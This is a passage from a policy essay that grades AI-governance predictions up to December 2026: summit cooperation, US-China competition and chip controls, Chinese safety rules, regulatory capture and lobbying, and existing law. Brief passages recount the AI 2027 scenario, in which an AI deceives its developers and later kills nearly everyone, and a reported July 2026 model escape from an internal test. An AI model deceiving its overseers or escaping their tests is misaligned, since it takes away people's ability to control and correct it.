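The Paris Call already contains much of this, so the compact's main advantage would be its membership. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The G20 normally works by consensus. It adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States was boycotting the summit, but an AI compact adopted the same way would leave out the country with most of the computing power.

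Britain is also delaying its own AI law while it seeks an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, AISI will still have no legal right to see a new model.

### Four tests of durable cooperation

"Durable cooperation" could mean anything from a yearly meeting to an inspectorate, so the table grades four versions of it separately.

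| Test | Checkable version, by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Governments had kept meeting about AI at least once a year | Borne out |
| Shared knowledge | An international scientific assessment was appearing regularly, with contributors from the US and China | Borne out |
| Common rules | The US, China and other countries with frontier developers had agreed on the same safety duties | Not borne out |
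| Enforcement | An international body could inspect developers or penalise them for breaking shared rules | Not borne out |

The first verdict falls to "partly borne out" if the meetings had to be mainly about safety, because the Paris and New Delhi meetings were not. The last two rise to "partly borne out" if the EU counts, since its AI Office can enforce one set of rules in 27 countries. But the EU proposed its AI law before the summits began, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it.

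Suleyman and Schmidt largely got what they asked for, since there are now two scientific assessments. The campaign for a treaty on catastrophic risk had failed by the same date. The Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The State of AI Report's forecast was still correct well past its deadline, since the summits had produced no binding rules two years later.

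Judging by the number of signatories, the prediction that the summits would fade was wrong. The fear that commerce would take them over was partly borne out. Investment came to dominate the official series, but safety then returned through other meetings. Altman and his colleagues gave no date for an inspectorate, so their forecast can't yet be judged. Guterres wants a UN framework by November 2027, and Britain, as G20 president, has until the end of that year to negotiate the Manchester Compact, so those outcomes are also still unknown.

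## The US-China race and China's engagement with AI safety

An international agreement without the United States and China would leave out most frontier AI development. Two predictions suggested that they would never agree to much. One was that they would race to build the most powerful AI and that the pressure to win would outweigh caution. The other was that China would ignore or reject AI safety, so American restraint would only give China the lead. Vice President JD Vance expressed that fear in a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, when he wondered whether an American pause would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

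The first prediction could come true without the second, because two governments that both fear AI may still race if neither trusts the other to stop.

### What makes a race

The pressure to race depends on what each government believes about the other's plans, how close the race is, and what it would lose by waiting. Suppose a year's delay for safety work would cut the chance of a catastrophe by *r* but raise the chance of losing the race by *q*. A government that considers a catastrophe *k* times as bad as losing should wait if *rk* is greater than *q*. With invented values of 5 percentage points for *r* and 50 for *q*, it should wait only if it considers a catastrophe more than ten times as bad as losing.

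A bigger lead lowers *q*, because the leader can wait and still be ahead. An agreement that both sides can verify also lowers *q*. But a government that expects its rival to rush ahead anyway will give *r* a lower value, since a catastrophe caused by the rival would hurt both countries.

### Two forecasts of the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence to give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. He predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a lead of a year or two would let the United States spend some of that time on safety, while a lead of a month or two would not. He wanted American labs to protect their lead by guarding their model weights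 and research secrets much more closely.

Spending on AI computing has grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. It is not yet clear whether the government AGI project he forecast will happen. In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, President Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission applies AI to scientific research and does not aim to build AGI.

His clearest mistake was to expect open models to fade while American companies' secrets gave them a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max were roughly three to six months behind the best proprietary models, at a fraction of the price. His defenders can say that the best models are still proprietary and that a lead of a few months is enough to keep a race going. But his security plan needed the lead to last, and guarding a model preserves a lead for only a few months if people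 can then download a similar one.

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China's government merges its companies' AI research in 2026 and steals an American model in 2027. OpenBrain's researchers later find evidence that their newest AI is deceiving them, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down with China close behind. In one ending the committee carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other it slows down and humans regain control.

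AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted for 2025. The scenario put OpenBrain, its fictional leading American company, three to nine months ahead of other companies, but the paper found that the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. It did not grade the gap with China. The scenario put DeepCent, its fictional leading Chinese company, about six months behind in mid-2026, which was close to the actual gap. The predicted merger of Chinese AI companies has not visibly happened, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still releasing competing models in 2026.

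### How far behind China is

The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so how far they trail the frontier is a rough measure of the gap between the US and China. Britain's AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A shorter lead in months can be a larger lead in capability. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 7 months, a model 8 months ahead can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long (2^(8/7)). If the length doubles every 4 months, a model 5.5 months ahead can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long (2^(5.5/4)). AISI's comparison also covers only one kind of skill, and companies in both countries may have stronger models that they keep private.

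Some of China's progress may come from copying, for example by training a model on the answers of a stronger American one. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If he is right, slower progress in America would slow China too, and the United States would lose less by waiting than a simple race model predicts.

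### Official plans and chip sales

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. China has officially aimed since 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting businesses and public services to use AI. These plans are ambitious industrial policy, but they are weak evidence that Chinese leaders are rushing toward superintelligence.

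Export controls are the most costly American attempt to stay ahead of China in AI. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The version adopted in 2023 sets the main threshold at a score of 4,800, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to score below the threshold, at about 2,370 (148 × 16). Its H200 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16).

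The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. It reversed that decision in July and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's performance score, in return for a 25% cut. These decisions suggest that the administration was not convinced that computing power would soon decide a military contest with China.

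The administration tightened its chip export controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users. The rule targets a gap in the earlier controls, which covered the shipment of chips but let Chinese companies rent them abroad. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries where the government sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed related restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

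China has been less eager to buy American AI chips than many people expected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, but had drawn few orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China's industry was probably many years behind. If it catches up, American export controls will do much less to slow China down.

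### Did the race defeat caution?

One testable version of the prediction about racing is that by December 2026 both governments would be making sacrifices to get or stay ahead. Both did: the United States gave up chip sales, and China gave up access to better foreign chips so that it could develop its own. However, the US reversals on chip sales show that Washington sometimes put money or diplomacy first.

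Some frontier models were held back over safety or security, contrary to the strongest version of the claim that the race would override caution. The US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. Fear of China reportedly contributed to the June order, so rivalry can also lead a government to restrict AI.

The claim was partly right if it meant that the race would keep Washington from adopting binding safety rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he and many other Republicans also oppose regulation for domestic reasons.

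Competition among American companies may have done more to weaken safety promises than competition with China. In the AI Futures Project's grading, the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, well below the gap AISI estimated for open-weight models. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, its nearest competitors were American. A government that wanted to give its companies more time for safety could therefore do a good deal domestically before China caught up.

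### What China has done at home

China has regulated AI since before most Western governments did, but its measures differ greatly in subject and force.

| Measure | Does it address catastrophic risk? | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Very little | Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service |
| Standard for security assessments, February 2024 | Mentioned as a long-term concern | Regulators use it when companies register services |
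| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024, revised in 2025 | Yes, including weapons and loss of control | Guidance only |
| Company safety commitments, December 2024 | Partly | Voluntary |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Yes, through research and discussion | No regulatory power |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, agreement signed in July 2026 | Not its main purpose | No known power to inspect developers |

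The generative AI rules have the most force. Companies that offer the public chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the 2024 standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

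China thus requires testing before release, which the US federal government still does not. But most of the tests are for politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy violations and similar harms. Under the 2024 standard, developers should also pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these. The rules also exempt research and development on models that companies do not offer to the public, so they probably would not cover a model that broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

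China's official AI Safety Governance Framework gives more weight to catastrophic risks. Its 2025 revision warns that people could lose control of AI and that AI could spread knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A standards committee under the internet regulator published it as guidance, so developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers, but did not name a level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model. Zhipu AI had gone further in May 2024 by signing the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop. By spring 2025, 12 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, but none of them were Chinese. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory later published a framework, written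 with the consultancy Concordia AI, that sets "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory. It gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it lacks the staff and government testing role of Britain's AISI. China does not belong to the international network of safety institutes.

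China and the United States have each been gathering international partners, but neither of the groups they lead has safety as its main purpose. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in 2025 and that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth.

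By December 2026 China had an official policy on catastrophic AI risk, so the prediction that it would ignore AI safety was wrong if it meant that China would have no such policy. If the prediction meant that China would place no binding duties on developers specifically to prevent catastrophe, it was correct, because none of the measures in the table imposes such duties. The same prediction would also have been correct about the US federal government.

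### What the governments agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed to hold talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Since then, the talks have covered more subjects but produced few details.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
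| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | New channels for consultation and dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. After the Beijing summit, a commentary published by Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the new channels.

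The most concrete agreement came in September. The White House said the two countries had created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua, China's state news agency, still called the subject artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both accounts included the incident channel.

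Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If both governments decide case by case what to report, they may not disclose embarrassing incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful even without much trust, although each side has reasons to hide what its best tests reveal.

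CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version could cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The Shenzhen agreement goes further than the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

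Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), the consultant George Chen said that talks on AI are harder than talks on farm goods, where both sides can show quick results.

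A prediction that the US and Chinese governments could not agree on any limit to AI development by December 2026 would have been right, though they did talk about AI risk. Their agreements cover communication and military use, and none restricts what a company in either country may train.

### Would China accept a verified slowdown?

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to negotiate with China to slow AI development for many years. The plan works only if China agrees, and people draw opposite conclusions from its diplomacy about whether it would.

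Those who think China might agree to a slowdown point out that its leaders have strong reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. The government checks what chatbots say about politics, so it is unlikely to welcome a machine it can't switch off. In April 2025, Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he proposed continued dialogue and joint work against the misuse of AI when he met Trump in September 2026. Because China is behind, it might also prefer a slowdown to continuing a race it expects to lose.

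Skeptics can draw the opposite conclusion from that last fact. A country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to stop, whatever it believes about safety, because it could use the time to catch up. Talk of cooperation also appeals to countries that dislike American dominance, which would help China recruit members for its new organization. Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty would be unstable because each country would have a strong incentive to break it and race to superintelligence.

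Verification is meant to solve this problem. Inspectors could count AI chips, check large data centers and compare their electricity use with the work their owners report, so a country that cheated would risk getting caught. The American rule on overseas data centers already requires the centers to identify their users, which is some of the information inspectors would need. But inspectors would also need to know about chips made in China. The more China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, the less inspectors could learn from American sales records.

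China gives up little by making these statements, so they aren't enough to establish whether it would accept inspections. Better evidence would be a specific offer to let foreigners inspect its data centers, or a decision to delay an advanced Chinese model until American developers delayed theirs. China has not publicly done either.

The United States has not made a detailed offer of its own, so the prediction that China would accept a verified slowdown is undecided. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A proposal with inspection terms at that meeting would reveal more about China's intentions than another general promise to keep humans in control.

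## Regulatory capture

Officials who write rules for AI need help from the companies that build it, because few other people know frontier models as well. This gives the companies a chance to shape regulation to serve themselves, which is called regulatory capture. They might ask for rules that shut out their rivals, or they might weaken the rules that apply to them. In 2023 three well-known figures in the industry warned that the largest AI labs were trying to shut out their rivals.

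### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen made the argument at greatest length, in a June 2023 essay for his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He started from a story economists tell about the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" wanted the ban because they thought drinking was harmful, and "bootleggers" wanted it because they could profit from selling illegal liquor. In AI, he argued, the Baptists are people who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are those who would profit if regulation protected them from competition. He expected the bootleggers to win and form a cartel.

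His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger. This shows that a law aimed at dominant firms can leave them dominant, though not that the law caused their growth.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open source, according to Business Insider. 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder* reported that he objected to proposals to license AI. Sam Altman had suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate that May. In a letter to readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng argued that governments should regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses a model, rather than the model itself. He added that some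 of the pressure in Washington came from people who wanted to keep open models away from foreign adversaries, a motive unrelated to protecting large labs.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*).

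These critics had interests of their own. Andreessen and Ng both invested in start-ups, and Meta was giving away the weights of its models.

Most policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* feared the opposite outcome, that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted the paper's 17 interviews in early 2024 and did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said companies were influencing policy through agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy.

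Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "capture" only for large firms backing strict rules that keep newcomers out. Their own definition also covers lobbying to weaken rules. It requires both that industry influenced the policy and that the policy harms the public interest, so a company that persuades officials to fix a bad rule does not meet it.

### What each prediction implies

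| | If large labs shut out rivals | If industry weakens the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that large labs support | Strict ones, especially if they burden open models | Weak ones, or a federal law that overrides stricter state laws |
| Developers below the thresholds | Few, so that start-ups have to comply | As many as possible |
| Licences | Required before training or release | None |
| Open-weight models | Restricted | Mostly unrestricted |

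California's SB 1047 was a good test of whether companies with closed models would use safety law against open competitors, because it could have made publishing the weights of a very capable model legally risky. OpenAI and Google earned their AI revenue mainly from closed models, so the bill gave them a chance to do this. But OpenAI opposed it, and Google raised objections, as did Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later described his feelings about the bill as mixed. He had feared that a law written before the risks were clear would create pointless work and miss the real dangers.

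The companies split differently over SB 53, which imposed lighter duties. Anthropic supported it, along with the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they already followed European or federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz complained about the cost to start-ups.

LeCun's accusation fits 2026 better than 2024. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three men he had named wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block models from the start. Hassabis preferred a body funded by industry and overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios pointed out that the three labs already had the lawyers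 and security staff to handle a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

But the three also had a more immediate reason to want rules. The US government had restricted or delayed frontier models twice that summer without a published procedure, and a company that expects the government to intervene may prefer to know the criteria.

It is unclear who drafted the White House accord that followed in September, but it is not legally binding, so it can do little to exclude anyone. The three labs reportedly reviewed the draft testing framework, an opportunity few start-ups have, though this does not mean they wrote it.

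### Thresholds, licences and open weights

The state laws' $500 million revenue threshold spares most start-ups the heaviest duties, which a law designed to crush them would not do.

Another a16z article, which first appeared in The Wall Street Journal, responds that large companies can praise open models at little risk to themselves because the requirements take effect just when an open model becomes a competitive threat. If compliance cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million but only 0.05% from one earning $20 billion. A start-up would therefore be exempt until it was big enough to compete, and would then spend forty times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as its established rival. This is a fair objection to any fixed cost, but 2% of revenue would inconvenience a company of that size without keeping it out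 of the market.

Neither American nor European law requires frontier developers to have a general licence to train or release a model, so Ng's fear about licences has not come true there. The closest thing to a licensing requirement was the US government's handling of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, which some people called de facto licensing. It restricted Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that were expected to benefit from licensing.

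Neither the United States nor the EU has banned open-weight models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a July letter supporting them, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign. Two of the companies LeCun had accused in 2023 were thus publicly defending open weights. The letter came just after the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download, had reached frontier-level performance.

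Anthropic took a harder line. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He did not call for a blanket ban on open models, but mandatory testing could still amount to a ban on the most capable ones. The developer of a closed model can pass a test by adding filters, but people who download an open model can remove its filters, so a careful tester would have to judge it without them. Whether such testing is regulatory capture or a reasonable precaution depends on how dangerous the unfiltered model is.

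### $79 million and a lost bet

Campaign spending also shows what AI companies and their investors want. Much of it goes through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals.

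| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
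| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost | Not a major bet |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on his race at $21.3 million, slightly below Stan's figures. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat was less of a victory for light regulation than it looked. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and attacking AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

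Both networks have high win rates, but such groups can raise their rates by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two still to face voters. White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losers. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

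Political spending can influence legislators even when it doesn't win elections, since a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that were never introduced. However, Leading the Future had not achieved its main federal goal of overriding state AI laws. NOTUS reported that members of both parties had opposed the two attempts in Congress to do so in 2025.

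In June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of political spending, listed $65 million in two dormant Meta committees and $1.9 million in spending by the company's committees.

The spending does not fit Andreessen's account of large labs paying for strict rules, because OpenAI's president and Andreessen himself were paying for light ones. In a later essay, a16z cited the bootlegger argument as the reason for its political programme, which it said would defend start-ups against established companies. Anthropic does fit the account, at least from the outside, since it gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free its remaining funds for campaigns.

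### Anthropic in June and October

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stricter regulation of itself. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside evaluation, strong security, and government power to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, though one that spent enough of its investors' money on research could be covered before it had earned anything.

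Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The table compares the draft with the June proposal, based on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

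| | June proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| When the government can block a model | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | When officials can show a court a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
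| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the proposal | Some overridden |

The most important word in the standard is "imminent." If evaluators think a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a judge might not call a 1% chance imminent. The standard would also have been hard to meet for GPT-5.6 Sol before the Hugging Face breach, since even the breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

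In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. The critics he cited included Bores, the candidate whom the Anthropic-backed network had spent about $15 million trying to elect.

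Anthropic replied that the draft represented its June proposals. The June text partly supports this. It allowed policymakers to begin with a lighter approach, included a request for safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and would also have let developers choose their own evaluators. But replacing a "significant" risk with an "imminent" one is a large concession. Anthropic acknowledged that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

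### Sincerity and self-interest

A company can sincerely favour rules that also suit it. If Anthropic believes that advanced AI is dangerous, it will invest in safety and then find safety rules easier to follow than its rivals do. An honest company and a cynical one would both support those rules, so people cannot infer Anthropic's motives from its support. Even Andreessen, who questioned his opponents' motives at length, wrote that people should judge his opponents' arguments on the merits.

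Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is sincere. If a sincere company would publish a proposal like Anthropic's 80% of the time and a cynical one 60% of the time, seeing the proposal should raise the observer's estimate only to 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). Better evidence comes from choices that a cynical company would rarely make, such as supporting a rule that costs it more than its competitors, or continuing to support a bill after an amendment removes the company's advantage. Private lobbying is also useful evidence, because a company has less to gain from looking virtuous when it expects nobody to find out.

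The leaked draft therefore counts against Anthropic more than the June proposal counts in its favour. It isn't conclusive, because a sincere company might offer Congress a weak bill if it thinks a strong one can't pass, and Amodei had defended modest transparency laws on similar grounds. That explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic also lobbied for the stronger bills already before Congress, or if a revised draft strengthened the blocking power instead of only tidying up the wording on state laws.

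### Verdicts on two kinds of capture

The prediction by Andreessen, Ng and LeCun can be read as saying that, by December 2026, large labs would obtain American or European laws that shut start-ups or open-weight models out of the market. This did not happen. The laws exempt most small developers from the heaviest duties, nobody needs a general licence, and Chinese and American companies still publish open weights. The prediction was partly right if it meant only that large labs would ask for such rules, because the heads of three leading labs now want a testing system that large companies could most easily afford.

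The rival prediction, which proved correct, was that by the same date governments would weaken or block at least one major law on frontier AI after AI companies or their investors lobbied against it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI and others opposed it, and European negotiators narrowed the AI Act's duties after start-ups and three governments objected. Lobbying was not the only cause in either case, and some academics and members of Congress also opposed the California bill. The stronger prediction that industry would prevent binding rules altogether was wrong in Europe and in three American states but has so far been right about Congress.

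Under the definition used by Wei and colleagues, it is undecided whether the weakened rules count as capture, because that would require showing that the public was worse off. Someone who thinks SB 1047 would have prevented a disaster will call the veto capture, while someone who thinks the bill would have driven away open-source developers will call the veto the result of good advice.

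## Existing law and regulators

Companies can lobby against new AI laws, but they already have to obey laws on fraud, negligence, discrimination and dangerous products. Some optimists expected courts and existing regulators to use those laws to deal with most harm from AI, without special legislation.

### "No AI exemption"

On 25 April 2023 four US agencies promised to use their existing powers against unlawful uses of automated systems. They were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Lina Khan, then head of the FTC, said in the CFPB's announcement, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The CFPB had already told lenders in 2022 that using a model too complex to explain did not excuse them from explaining why they refused credit.

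The agencies were mainly concerned with bias in credit, housing and employment, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal agencies issue joint statement on potential for unlawful bias and discrimination* (2023). Lawyers writing on JD Supra thought the statement said nothing new and read it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. Applying existing laws to AI also depends on having officials who want to enforce them. All four officials quoted in the announcement had left their posts by the end of February 2025, and by July 2026 the FTC was arguing against state rules on AI discrimination.

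In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that most high-risk sectors are already heavily regulated, whether or not they use AI. In their view, people who call AI unregulated look only for rules about models and overlook rules about uses. They also argued that those rules slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives regulators time to fill gaps. For example, regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that pause trading, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

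Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to work better for some uses of AI than for others. They thought some uses would resemble cars, whose failures are usually obvious and immediately hurt the maker's reputation, while others would resemble social media. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, and regulators have been slow to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that doubts about what caused a harm would limit what lawsuits could achieve, and that fear of lawsuits might discourage useful technology. They preferred resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

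In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. But they now say that institutions, though a source of stability, "need serious reforms", and they criticise people who treat existing governance as fixed. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. Now they and Bommasani are starting a nonprofit, STABL, that will study that speed, including whether AI can automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called for resilience and for new rules where gaps appeared in the 2025 essay, so they have not reversed their position, but their optimism now depends more openly on somebody carrying out the reforms.

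### How a lawsuit is supposed to make AI safer

Under liability law, someone who suffers a harm must prove what caused it and identify a person or company responsible. A court then orders a remedy, and other companies become more careful to avoid similar orders.

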